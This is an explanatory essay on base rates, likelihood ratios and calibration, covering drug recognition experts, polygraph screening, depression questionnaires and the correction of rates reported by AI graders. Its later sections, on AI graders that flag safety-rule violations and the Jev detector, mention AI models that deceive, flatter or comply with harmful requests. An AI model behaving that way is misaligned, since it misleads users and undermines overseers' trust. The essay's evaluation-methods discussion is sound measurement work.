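Downey assumes that all 18 released suspects were free of drugs, and that the 28 who gave no blood had taken drugs at the same rate as those who did. That gives about 188 drug users among 219 suspects, a base rate of 86 percent. He then assumes a sensitivity of 99 percent and finds that a specificity of 60 percent reproduces the published result. Per hundred suspects, these rates give 85.1 true positives and 5.6 false positives, so 94 percent of positive opinions are correct. The likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.40, or about 2.5. If half the drivers had taken drugs, a positive opinion would be right 71 percent of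 the time.

Downey calls his assumptions generous to the police, and the one about the 18 released suspects is doing nearly all the work. With 188 drug users and 13 others among the 201 positives, it is easy to see what happens if the assumption changes:

| Released suspects who were free of drugs | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio | Chance of drugs at a 50% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
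| All 18 | 100% | 58% | 2.4 | 70% |
| 9 of 18 | 95% | 41% | 1.6 | 62% |
| None | 91% | 0% | 0.9 | 48% |

The last row is very unlikely, but the published 94 percent does not rule it out. A positive opinion could be modest evidence of drug use or no evidence at all, depending on what tests of the 18 untested people would have shown.

Downey's example of a different group comes from Cobb County, Georgia, where a drug recognition expert arrested four drivers for driving under the influence of cannabis. All four denied using it, and their blood tests found no evidence of recent use. The officer had stopped them for erratic driving, which can also come from tiredness, distraction or alcohol, so he began his evaluation with much less reason to suspect drugs than the experts in Los Angeles had. Downey uses a 50 percent base rate as an illustration, since nobody knows the real one.

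Later studies were larger but had the same gap. In a Canadian study of 1,349 evaluations from 2009, there were only nine cases in which experts said that a driver had taken drugs and the laboratory found none. In a Quebec study published in 2021, the laboratory found at least one potentially impairing drug in 98 percent of 2,982 cases. The New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Michael Olenowski* (2023) notes that the researchers typically had no laboratory results for drivers whom the experts had cleared. Replication guards against chance and local peculiarities, but it cannot fill this gap when every new study leaves out the same people.

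### Two error rates from the same 82 drivers

Before *State v. Olenowski* reached New Jersey's Supreme Court, lower courts had convicted a man of driving under the influence of drugs after two incidents in 2015, partly on the evidence of drug recognition experts. The Supreme Court appointed a retired judge to examine whether such evidence was reliable enough for court, and he heard 16 witnesses over 42 days. The hearing also produced the records of every evaluation in the state in 2017 and 2018, which were much better data than the older studies had.

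There were 2,551 evaluations of real drivers with a laboratory result. In 105 of them the laboratory found no drugs, and in 82 of those 105 the expert had said that the driver was under the influence of drugs. The state put the false positive rate at about 3 percent, and the Public Defender, who represented the defence, put it at 78 percent. Both figures come from the same 82 drivers:

- 82/2,551 = 3.2 percent of all the drivers
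- 82/105 = 78 percent of the drivers without drugs

Only the second calculation follows the definition of a false positive rate, and the court rejected the first as a mistake. If the rate really were 78 percent, a positive opinion would be weak evidence of drug use. Its likelihood ratio would be at most 1/0.78, or about 1.3, even if the experts caught every driver who had taken drugs.

But the 78 percent is not reliable either. The laboratory can miss drugs that are below its detection threshold, have left the driver's body or are too new for its tests, so some of the 82 opinions were probably right. More importantly, experts often did not ask for a urine sample when they thought a driver was sober. Those drivers are missing from the 105, just as the unchecked negatives were missing from the invented example, and their absence inflates the false positive rate. About 1,600 of the 5,855 evaluations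 in the full records, which include training cases, had no laboratory result. If 200 of these were drug-free drivers whom an expert had correctly cleared, the false positive rate would fall to 82/305, or 27 percent. Criminal Legal News reports that outside groups advising the court put the rate "somewhere between 20% and 78%", and it would be hard to narrow that range much.

Some laboratory errors also make the experts look more accurate than they are. About 90 percent of the state's tests used urine, which can show traces of a drug for days after its effects have worn off. If a driver smoked cannabis two days earlier and an expert wrongly says she is under the influence, the opinion counts as correct in the records.

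The experts also often knew that the driver had admitted using drugs before they formed an opinion. Drivers had made such admissions in 87 percent of the real cases. According to the dissenting opinion, one of the state's statisticians testified that experts were over 1,800 percent more likely than chance to predict the laboratory result when the driver had made an admission, but only 90 percent more likely when the driver had not. Experts are entitled to ask about drug use, but a jury that hears both the admission and the expert's opinion may count the same evidence twice.

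Overall, 91 to 95 percent of the opinions were correct. Since the laboratory found drugs in 96 percent of the drivers, someone who said "drugs" every time would have done at least as well. The court replied that the experts also say which of seven categories the drugs belong to, which no one could do by always giving the same answer. That is a fair defence of the method for identifying the kind of drug, but it doesn't show that the experts can tell which drivers have taken drugs.

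### A trial with a placebo

A trial of cannabis avoided most of these problems. UC San Diego's *Can Field Sobriety Tests Identify Drivers Under the Influence of Cannabis?* describes how Thomas Marcotte and colleagues randomly assigned 184 regular cannabis users to smoke either a cigarette with THC, the main intoxicating ingredient of cannabis, or a placebo. Highly trained officers then gave everyone a set of field sobriety tests at four points over about four hours. Neither the officers nor the participants knew who had smoked THC.

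Random assignment means that the two groups should differ only in what they smoked, apart from chance. Everyone has a known status, including those who passed, so verification bias cannot arise. And 63 people received the placebo, enough to give a rough false positive rate. About an hour after smoking, the officers' judgements were as follows:

| Officers' judgement | Received THC | Received placebo |
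|---|---|---|
| Impaired | 98 | 31 |
| Not impaired | 23 | 32 |
| Total | 121 | 63 |

The officers judged 81 percent of the THC group impaired and 49 percent of the placebo group. The likelihood ratio is therefore:

(98/121)/(31/63) = 0.81/0.49 = 1.6

With groups of this size, the true figure could plausibly be between about 1.3 and 2.1. A fail would raise the chance that a person had smoked THC from 50 to 62 percent if half the people tested had smoked it, and from 20 to 29 percent if one in five had. The officers were far more confident, suspecting THC in 99 percent of the people who failed, including nearly all of those who had smoked a placebo.

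The trial tested only part of what a drug recognition expert does. The officers did not see anyone drive, and they could not interview participants to find out what they had taken. UC San Diego notes that officers might do better with this information. The participants had used cannabis on about 17 of the previous 30 days, so the results may not apply to occasional users, who have less tolerance, or to people on other drugs. The participants were also aged 21 to 55, so the trial gives little evidence of how often older people fail while sober.

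The 1.6 is a likelihood ratio for having just smoked THC, not for being impaired. The ratio for impairment could be higher or lower, because some people in the THC group may have been able to drive perfectly well, while some in the placebo group may have been tired or generally poor drivers. Participants also used a driving simulator, and the results of some of the sobriety tests were related to how well they drove. For example, the odds of impaired simulator driving were about three times as high among people who showed at least two clues on the one-leg stand. A link between one test and simulated driving is encouraging, but it does not give the probability that a driver who fails the whole set of tests is unsafe.

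### What the court allowed the experts to say

The New Jersey Supreme Court voted five to two in November 2023 to admit the evidence of drug recognition experts, with restrictions. It assessed the method's reliability by whether it can be tested, whether there is published, peer-reviewed research on it, what its error rate and standards are, and whether the field accepts it. The majority thought the method did well on standards, publication and acceptance, but called the evidence on testing and false positives "largely inconclusive", mainly because almost everyone the experts evaluate has taken a drug.

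In New Jersey, an expert may now testify only that the evaluation results are "consistent with" the use of certain categories of drugs. The expert may not say that drugs impaired the driver, which the state has to prove with other evidence. The police must also make a reasonable attempt to get a laboratory test, or have a good reason for not doing so. The court threw out the defendant's convictions because the experts in his case had said more than is now allowed.

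The restriction addresses the gap between taking a drug and being impaired, but does less to address the missing false positive rate. Saying that signs are "consistent with" drug use means that people who have taken drugs often show them. That describes sensitivity, but not how often sober people show the same signs. In the cannabis trial, failing the sobriety tests was consistent with having smoked THC, but half of those who had smoked a placebo also failed. A juror who hears "consistent with" will probably take it as evidence of guilt, and can't tell whether the likelihood ratio is 10 or 1.

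The majority opinion makes a related mistake. It takes the high sensitivity in the state's records, between 82.5 and 92.6 percent, to mean that a positive opinion is very often correct. How often a positive opinion is correct is the positive predictive value, which was also high in these records, but largely because 96 percent of the drivers had drugs in their bodies.

Justice Pierre-Louis, joined by the chief justice, would have excluded the evidence. She wrote that the state had not produced a single study of whether the experts can identify impairment, and that their error rate was unknown at best and unacceptably high at worst. She also doubted that the new wording would help much, since a judge or jury could easily treat an expert's statement about consistency as all the proof they needed. In *People v. Bowden* (2022), the Michigan Court of Appeals had excluded an expert's evidence for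 a similar reason. The studies before it tested whether experts could detect a drug in the blood, but the prosecution wanted to show that the driver was impaired. The New Jersey majority accepted this point but thought the evidence could still serve a more modest purpose. In light of its ruling, the New Jersey Appellate Division reconsidered and reversed a conviction for driving while intoxicated that it had earlier upheld in *State v. Rowek*.

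The majority also argued that a proper field study is impossible, because police would have to detain large numbers of drivers without good reason to suspect them of taking drugs. In laboratory studies, researchers cannot ethically give people the high doses and mixtures that drivers take, and volunteers who don't know what they have taken cannot admit to it. Despite these obstacles to a complete study, police could fill one of the largest gaps without stopping anyone new, by asking every driver they evaluate for a sample, including those the expert clears. Some drivers would refuse, and laboratory tests would still not measure impairment, but researchers could estimate how often the experts are wrong about drivers who have taken nothing, which none of the field studies has been able to do.

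## Why does the same result mean something different in another group?

Positive opinions in New Jersey were usually right largely because nearly all the drivers had drugs in their bodies. By contrast, hardly any government employees are spies, so nearly everyone who fails a screening test for spies is innocent, even if the test is fairly accurate.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

A polygraph records physiological responses such as heart rate while an examiner asks questions, and the examiner infers from the record whether the person is lying. The US Department of Energy has used it to screen employees. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) calculates the results of such screening for 10,000 hypothetical employees, 10 of them spies. It assumes a more accurate test than the research supports, and compares a cut-off that catches most spies with one that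 flags fewer people. The last three rows below follow from its counts.

| | Cut-off that catches most spies | Stricter cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 of 9,990 | 39 of 9,990 |
| Likelihood ratio of a fail | 5 | 51 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Chance that someone who passes is a spy | 0.02% | 0.08% |

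With the first cut-off, a fail multiplies the odds that someone is a spy by 5, which is higher than the San Diego officers' 3.4. But those odds start at 1 to 999, so someone who fails still has only a 1 in 200 chance of being a spy. With the stricter cut-off, a fail is strong evidence by the usual rule of thumb, yet 95 percent of those who fail are loyal and eight of the ten spies pass. The stricter test classifies more than 99.5 percent of employees correctly, which is still below the 99.9 percent achieved by passing everybody.

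The likelihood ratio would have to be about 1,000 for a failed test to mean even a 50 percent chance that the employee is a spy. To reach that ratio, a test that caught eight of the ten spies could flag only eight loyal employees, instead of 1,598.

The same polygraph could be useful in a different situation. Suppose a file has disappeared from an office, and one of the four people with a key must have taken it. If one of them fails a test with a likelihood ratio of 5, her odds of being the thief rise from 1/3 to 5/3, a 62 percent chance.

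The committee noted that doctors only occasionally screen for such rare conditions. When they do, either the test is much more accurate than a polygraph or there is a better follow-up test for those who test positive. The polygraph has no such follow-up, so the committee advised agencies that insisted on using it to treat a failed test as a reason to investigate further, not as grounds for action against an employee.

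### Why so many people answer 95 percent

In 1978, Casscells and colleagues found that most of the doctors and medical students they asked overestimated how often a positive result is correct. Manrai, Bhatia and colleagues put the problem to 61 doctors, hospital staff and students in *Medicine's Uncomfortable Relationship With Math* (2014). They asked how likely it is that someone who tests positive has the disease, if the disease affects 1 person in 1,000 and the test has a false positive rate of 5 percent.

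Of 1,000 people, one has the disease and about 50 of the other 999 test positive, so the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease is about 1 in 51, or 2 percent. The question doesn't give the test's sensitivity, but the answer is 2 percent even if the test catches every case. Only 14 of the 61 people asked got this right. The most common answer, given by 27, was 95 percent.

A doctor can arrive at 95 percent by either of two mistakes. One is the confusion of the inverse, which here means reading "5 percent of healthy people test positive" as "5 percent of people who test positive are healthy". The other is base-rate neglect, which means ignoring how rare the disease is. The likelihood ratio here is 1/0.05 = 20, so a doctor who starts from even odds instead of 1 to 999 gets 20/21, or about 95 percent. We therefore can't tell from the answer alone which mistake a particular doctor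 made.

*Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* gives figures for a well-known mammogram problem, adapted from a study by Eddy: 1 percent of the women screened have breast cancer, 80 percent of those with cancer test positive, and so do 9.6 percent of those without it. The probability that a woman who tests positive has cancer is therefore 7.8 percent. Someone who confuses this with the probability that a woman with cancer tests positive will say 80 percent, and someone who ignores the base rate will say 89 percent. According to *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians*, research by Hoffrage and Gigerenzer found that clinicians often make the first mistake and get problems in this form right only about 10 percent of the time.

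Someone who ignores the base rate and starts from even odds will overstate the likelihood of the property when fewer than half of those tested have it, which is nearly always so in screening, and understate it when more than half do. In San Diego, where 72 percent of the drivers were over the limit, that person would have put the chance after a positive estimate at 77 percent, when it was 90.

Replacing percentages with natural frequencies helps, which *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* defines as counts that preserve the base rate. Of 1,000 women, 10 have breast cancer, and 8 of these test positive. Of the 990 without it, about 95 test positive. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer. All the counts have to come from the same group of women. Saying that 80 of every 100 women with cancer test positive, and about 10 of every 100 without it, also uses whole numbers,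 but it leaves out how many women have cancer, which people tend to neglect.

Natural frequencies help, but most people evidently still need someone to finish the calculation for them. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* cites a 2017 meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs in which 76 percent of participants still got the answer wrong. About one in four got it right, which is better than the one in ten among Hoffrage and Gigerenzer's clinicians, although the participants were different and included laypeople.

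### When the error rates move too

Sensitivity and specificity can also differ between groups, as they did for the test for bacterial infection. Sensitivity is an average over everyone who has the property, and specificity is an average over everyone who lacks it. Both can therefore change when the mix of people changes (the spectrum effect), even if each person's chance of testing positive stays the same.

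Suppose that a depression questionnaire (an invented one) gives a positive result for these shares of people:

- 95 percent of people with severe depression
- 65 percent of people with mild depression
- 25 percent of people who are physically ill but not depressed
- 5 percent of healthy people

Suppose a depression questionnaire detects 95 percent of severe cases and 65 percent of milder ones. Researchers validate it on depressed patients from a psychiatric clinic, 80 percent of whom have severe depression, and on healthy volunteers. They get a sensitivity of 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 65 = 89 percent and a false positive rate of 5 percent, for a likelihood ratio of about 18. A hospital then uses the questionnaire on a general ward, where only 20 percent of the depressed patients have severe depression and the patients without depression are physically ill. Sensitivity there is 71 percent and the false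 positive rate is 25 percent, so the likelihood ratio is 2.8. If one in five patients on the ward is depressed, a patient who tests positive has a 42 percent chance of being depressed. The hospital would have calculated 82 percent using the likelihood ratio from the published study.

Physical illness matters in this example because it can cause poor sleep, exhaustion and loss of appetite, which a questionnaire may count as signs of depression. *Depression prevalence based on the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale* points out that self-report questionnaires do not investigate medical conditions that cause similar symptoms. A clinician can ask about those conditions in an interview.

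The National Research Council's committee noted that truthful people may react to a polygraph as liars do if they are anxious about the test, belong to a stigmatised group or know that others think them guilty. A trained spy may know how to control her responses, which would lower the test's sensitivity for the people it is meant to catch. All 57 studies that the committee used to estimate accuracy concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes, where it is clear what counts as a lie. In screening, examiners ask whether an employee has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person, and an honest employee may not be sure of the answer. The committee concluded that polygraphs are almost certainly less accurate in screening than in investigations of specific incidents, so the table of 10,000 employees is roughly a best case.

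### Counting cases with a questionnaire

Besides interpreting one person's result, researchers use tests to estimate how common a property is, usually by reporting the share of people who test positive. That share can be far from the true rate even when the test is fairly accurate.

The PHQ-9 is a nine-question questionnaire about symptoms of depression, scored from 0 to 27. Diagnostic interviews take time and trained staff, so researchers often report the share of people who score 10 or more as the prevalence of depression. *Patient Health Questionnaire-9 scores do not accurately estimate depression prevalence* (Levis, Benedetti and colleagues, 2020) pooled 44 studies in which people had both filled in the questionnaire and had a diagnostic interview. According to the interviews, 1,389 of the 9,242 participants, or 15 percent, had major depression. Using the share who scored 10 or more overestimated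 the prevalence. Psychiatric News reports that the researchers expect other screening questionnaires to do the same.

Suppose a depression questionnaire has a sensitivity and specificity of 85 percent each, and 150 of 1,000 people are depressed. About 128 of the 150 score above the cut-off, and so do 15 percent of the other 850, which is another 128. The apparent prevalence is therefore 26 percent instead of 15, because the 128 false positives outnumber the 22 depressed people missed. If only 50 of the 1,000 were depressed, the apparent prevalence would be 18 or 19 percent, nearly four times too high, because a rarer condition leaves more people who can produce false positives.

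Raising the cut-off can make the number of positive results match the number of depressed people, but only at one base rate. With a sensitivity of 60 percent and a specificity of 93 percent, the missed cases and the false positives cancel out if 15 percent of people are depressed. If only 5 percent are, the apparent prevalence is almost 10 percent.

The size of the error also varies widely between real groups. *Criterion-related validity and reliability of the Urdu version* reports that about a third of 1,731 pregnant women in Pakistan scored 10 or more, while interviews found depression in 26 percent. That overestimate is proportionally much smaller, as expected where depression is so common. *Current major depressive syndrome measured with the Patient Health Questionnaire-9*, a German survey of 4,483 adults, reports a lower rate from the questionnaire than from the interview, 2.7 percent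 against 3.9. The German researchers used a stricter scoring rule, which looks at which symptoms a person has instead of adding up points.

The German totals are fairly close, but the two methods often disagreed about who was depressed. Only 1.5 percent of the adults counted as depressed by both. They made up just over half of the questionnaire's cases and 38 percent of the interview's cases. A prevalence estimate can therefore be about right even when the test misclassifies many people.

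### Correcting the rate from an AI grader

If sensitivity and specificity are known, there is a way to correct the observed rate, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Positive results come partly from people with the property and partly from people without it:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

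true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

AI researchers have recently taken up the formula, because they often use one language model to grade the output of another. Suppose a developer wants to know how often its model breaks a safety rule. An AI grader applies a rubric to a large number of transcripts and flags 8 percent of them as violations. When people check a sample, they find that the grader flags 90 percent of real violations and correctly passes 95 percent of clean transcripts. Then:

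true rate = (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03/0.85 = 3.5 percent

Of 1,000 transcripts, about 35 contain violations. The grader flags 32 of those and 48 of the 965 clean ones, so the raw figure of 80 is more than twice the corrected one. The correction fixes the total, but someone still has to read the 80 flagged transcripts to find the 32 real violations.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect grader overstates low rates and understates high ones. The invented grader would report a true rate of one third correctly and overstate any lower rate. The paper tests the correction on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. GPT-4.1-mini guessed the votes for six models, and the correction brought the estimated win rate closer to the real one for all six.

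The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of the grader's error rates, and when violations are rare, its accuracy depends almost entirely on the estimate of specificity. If people checked 100 clean transcripts and the grader passed 95 of them, its true specificity could plausibly be from 0.89 to 0.98. The corrected rate is 6.8 percent if specificity is 0.98 and zero if it is 0.92. Below 0.92 the corrected rate is negative, which is impossible and probably means the grader's specificity is higher than the value used.

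People have to label transcripts anyway, and in this example they would do better to skip the grader, label a random sample and count the violations. By Lee and colleagues' formulas, 1,000 hand-labelled transcripts would give the true rate to within about 1.1 percentage points. Using the same labels to correct the grader would give it to within about 1.6, however many transcripts the grader read. None of the seven AI graders they tried on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to beat hand labelling, although GPT-4.1-mini was on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. The correction makes most sense when the grader is very accurate, or when people have already measured its errors and can reuse the measurements.

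### When the correction fails

The spectrum effect also matters when researchers reuse a grader's measured error rates on new data. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if violations become more or less common, provided that the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction this way. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviews of scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, it recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones, and the researchers used these rates to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs. They state that this assumes constant error rates. The false positive rate is also based on only three mistakes, so it could plausibly be anything from 1 to 9 percent.

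The assumption is especially risky when researchers compare two models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this with Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Both models answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic questions with known answers, so Fiedler could check the AI graders against those answers. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the grader.

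| | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw grades | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Rogan-Gladen, same error rates for both models | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Human labels for each model, refined with the grader | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the raw grades put it well behind, and the correction put it much further behind. The true difference was well outside the corrected confidence interval (−49 to −19). A second grader produced the same reversal.

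The grader was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Fiedler measures a grader's quality with Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. In biology, Mistral Large scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. It often accepted Gemma's wrong answers, perhaps because they were more convincing. J is also the denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula, so a small J magnifies every error in the numerator. Using separate error rates for each model removed the bias towards Qwen but gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, which is too wide to be useful.

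The last row of the table uses a method called PPI++. It starts from human labels for the model being tested and uses the grader only to refine them, giving a worse grader less weight. It did best in both subjects, though it estimated Gemma's lead in biology at about three times its actual size.

Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before trusting a corrected comparison. That would have exposed the problem in biology but not in mathematics, where the grader's quality differed so little between the models that the difference could have been chance. The correction still roughly doubled the error in mathematics, because when two models are nearly equal, a small remaining bias is enough to make one look clearly better.

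### How often people ask

Even with a perfect grader, the failure rate on a safety benchmark depends on which requests its designers put in. In January 2026, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* proposed weighting failures by how common each kind of request is in real use:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

The paper applies this to Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. The refusal rates come from a benchmark called AIR 2024, and the shares of real requests come from WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations with chatbots.

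| Kind of request | Refused in the benchmark | Share of real requests | Expected failures per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 70 |
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 10 |

(These figures follow the paper's appendix. A table in its main text swaps the refusal rates for sexual content and violence.)

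The refusal rates for sexual content and violence are similar, but the model would fail about ten times as often on sexual content, because people ask for it far more. Accounting for how often people make each kind of request is better than averaging the four refusal rates, which would treat all four kinds as equally common.

However, the multiplication is valid only if the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses the benchmark's. Most of the AIR 2024 prompts are machine-written, and real ones may be milder, vaguer or more cleverly worded, so the spectrum effect applies here too. The shares are also uncertain, because WildChat's users are not typical of all chatbot users, as the paper acknowledges, and the software needed to sort a million requests by topic makes mistakes. If a classifier wrongly marked one innocent request in 2,000 as being about self-harm, those errors alone would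 produce the whole 0.05 percent.

The weighted figures also count every failure equally, although one bad answer about self-harm may do more damage than a thousand explicit stories. The paper adds a severity weight in a second example, on how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental-health problems. For scenarios involving a suicide attempt, it estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has about 14 times the potential for harm of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, even though both models gave answers rated below "good" 12.5 percent of the time. The difference comes mainly from the estimate that 59 percent of these teenagers use ChatGPT and 3 percent use Claude. The 14-fold estimate is useful to a health agency deciding where to step in first, but the 12.5 percent is more relevant to a parent choosing between the two models.

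Weighting by real use works worst for very rare requests. If a kind of request never appears in a sample of a million real ones, its true share could still be as high as three in a million. On a service that handles a billion requests, the weighted score would then give zero weight to as many as 3,000 of them.

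## When can a score be read as a probability?

In the examples so far, someone had to work out the probability from a result, a likelihood ratio and a base rate. Some tests give a probability directly. A detector of AI-written text may report 98 percent, and a table for a reoffending scale may give 20 percent for a man with a certain score. But many percentages are not probabilities, and people can take such a number at face value only if it matches how often the property occurs in cases like the one they are judging.

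### Shares, ranks and probabilities

A percentage can be a share of the available points, a rank among those who took the test, or a stated probability. Only a stated probability is a claim about how often something happens, so it is the only one of the three that can be calibrated or miscalibrated.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its "AGI score" is the share of 100 points a system earns, with up to ten points for each of ten abilities, such as mathematics, working memory and visual processing. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 percent, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 percent. This does not mean there is a 57 percent chance that GPT-5 is an AGI. The paper's definition requires a score of 100 percent, so GPT-5 was not one. It is also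 doubtful that GPT-5 was 57 percent of the way to AGI, since it got full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories. The paper warns that the total "could be misleading", because a system could score 90 percent and still be unable to retain anything new.

A rank depends on who else took the test, so it can rise while the probability of the hidden property falls. In the invented study of 1,000 drivers, of whom 20 percent were impaired, a driver with five signs showed more signs than 85 percent of the others, and her chance of impairment was 81 percent. At the checkpoint, where 4 percent of drivers are impaired, the same likelihood ratios would put her above 95 percent of the drivers, but her chance of impairment would be 42 percent. Her rank would be higher because a larger share of the drivers there are sober, which also makes her less likely to be impaired.

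### How to check a stated probability

A test is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that about 70 percent of the cases it gives a 70 percent probability have the property. Calibration is separate from discrimination, which is how well the test ranks cases. Researchers usually measure discrimination with the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random case with the property gets a higher score than a random case without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

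A perfect ranking can come with badly wrong probabilities. Suppose a camera system watches ten drivers and assigns a 90 percent chance of impairment to the two who are impaired and 60 percent to the eight who are sober. Its AUROC is 1 because both impaired drivers score higher than all the sober ones, and halving every score would not change that ranking. But the system rates all eight sober drivers as probably impaired, and its probabilities add up to an expected 6.6 impaired drivers when there are only two.

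With more drivers, someone can check the camera's numbers properly. Suppose it gives only three different answers to 1,000 drivers:

| Stated chance of impairment | Drivers | Impaired | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 510 | 30 | 6% |
| 50% | 300 | 60 | 20% |
| 80% | 190 | 95 | 50% |

A calibration plot graphs the same comparison, with the stated probability along the bottom and the observed share up the side. When a test gives many different answers, researchers usually sort the cases by stated probability, split them into ten equal groups and plot one point per group, as *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* describes. A calibrated test produces points close to the diagonal. The camera's three points are all well below the diagonal, so the camera's probabilities are too high.

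The calibration intercept and slope summarise the plot by fitting a line to the logarithms of the odds:

log odds observed = intercept + slope × log odds stated

The ideal is an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. The camera's stated odds are 0.25, 1 and 4, and the observed odds are a quarter of the stated odds in every row. Its slope is therefore 1, and its intercept is the natural logarithm of one quarter, about −1.4. A negative intercept means that the probabilities are generally too high, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme. For example, with an intercept of 0 and a slope of 0.5, a stated 90 percent would correspond to an observed 75 percent, and a stated 10 percent to an observed 25 percent. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, point out that a test can have nearly ideal values for both and still stray from the diagonal, because a straight line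 can't capture every kind of error. They mention a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the property and 200 without it for a precise curve.

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the stated and observed percentages, weighted by the number of cases in each group. For the camera it is:

0.51 × 0.14 + 0.30 × 0.30 + 0.19 × 0.30 = 0.22

So the stated probabilities are off by 22 percentage points on average. The ECE is easy to understand, but it doesn't show whether the probabilities are too high or too low. It is also rarely zero in a small sample, even for a perfectly calibrated test, because observed shares vary by chance.

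The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counting 1 for an impaired driver and 0 for a sober one. Lower is better. The camera scores 0.178. Assigning every driver the base rate of 18.5 percent would score better, at 0.151, even though it doesn't distinguish between drivers. If the camera's three probabilities were 6, 20 and 50 percent, its Brier score would be 0.124. Its AUROC would be 0.77 either way, so a study that reported only the AUROC would not show that the camera's probabilities are inaccurate.

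This matters whenever people act on the probability itself. Van Calster and colleagues describe another group's study of two million patients, which compared two British models that predict a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUROC than QRISK2 (0.776 against 0.771), but it overestimated the risk. If doctors treated everyone with a predicted risk of at least 20 percent, they would treat 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 using QRISK2 and 206 using NICE Framingham. Choosing the model with the higher AUROC would therefore lead them to treat almost twice as many men.

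### Moving a probability to another group

A stated probability already contains a base rate, usually that of the data on which someone built the test. If the base rate is different where people use the test, they have to take out the old one and put in the new one:

new odds = stated odds × (new base-rate odds ÷ old base-rate odds)

Suppose developers train a detector on data in which half the cases have the property, and the detector reports 0.80 for a new case. Where people use the detector, 5 percent of cases have the property.

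- stated odds = 0.80/0.20 = 4
- old base-rate odds = 0.50/0.50 = 1
- new base-rate odds = 0.05/0.95 = 0.053
- new odds = 4 × 0.053 = 0.21
- probability = 0.21/1.21 = 0.17

The same evidence supports a probability of about 17 percent instead of 80. Developers often train detectors on equal numbers of positives and negatives because it makes training easier, so adjustments this large may be common. The camera's errors resemble this kind of error. It would overstate the odds of impairment fourfold if it had been trained on a group in which 48 percent of drivers were impaired and then used on one in which 18.5 percent were.

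The adjustment assumes that the 0.80 was calibrated in the original group and that only the proportions have changed, which means the likelihood ratio behind the 0.80 is the same in the new group.

The second assumption is plausible when the property produces the signs, as drunkenness produces swaying. It is less plausible when the signs come first, as smoking comes before heart disease. If a town has more heart disease only because more people smoke, a smoker's risk there may be the same as anywhere else, and a good model's scores already reflect the smoking. Raising everyone's probability to match the higher base rate would count the smoking twice.

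Van Calster and colleagues describe a case in which the adjustment would have moved the predictions in the wrong direction. Researchers built a model to predict blocked coronary arteries in patients with chest pain, using data in which 31 percent of patients had the condition. Others then tested it in Innsbruck, Austria, where 44 percent had it. The model's predictions there were too high (intercept −1.04) and too extreme (slope 0.63), although the higher base rate would lead one to expect predictions that were too low. The formula would have multiplied every patient's odds by about 1.75, making the overestimate worse. The model may have overestimated risk because the Innsbruck patients had more risk factors, to which it gave too much weight. Refitting the model to the Innsbruck data improved its calibration, but that requires knowing which of several thousand patients had the condition.

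### A detector that was calibrated only on average

In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (September 2026) tested Jev, an AI model made by the company TypeSafe AI and meant to give calibrated answers. Given a text and a yes-or-no question about it, Jev gives the probability that the answer is yes. The researchers used it to look for ten kinds of misbehaviour by other AI models, including deception, flattery and complying with harmful requests, and compared its answers with the labels from existing benchmarks.

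On the 31 benchmarks where they could ask Jev a general yes-or-no question, it was well calibrated overall, with an ECE of 0.047 when they pooled all the answers. But the median ECE within a single benchmark was 0.168. Some of that is chance, because a perfectly calibrated detector would have shown about 0.074 on benchmarks of this size. Even so, 24 of the 31 were worse than chance could easily explain. The ranking was much better, with a median AUROC of 0.886. (Over a wider set of 48 data files, the median ECE was 0.150 and the median AUROC 0.905.)

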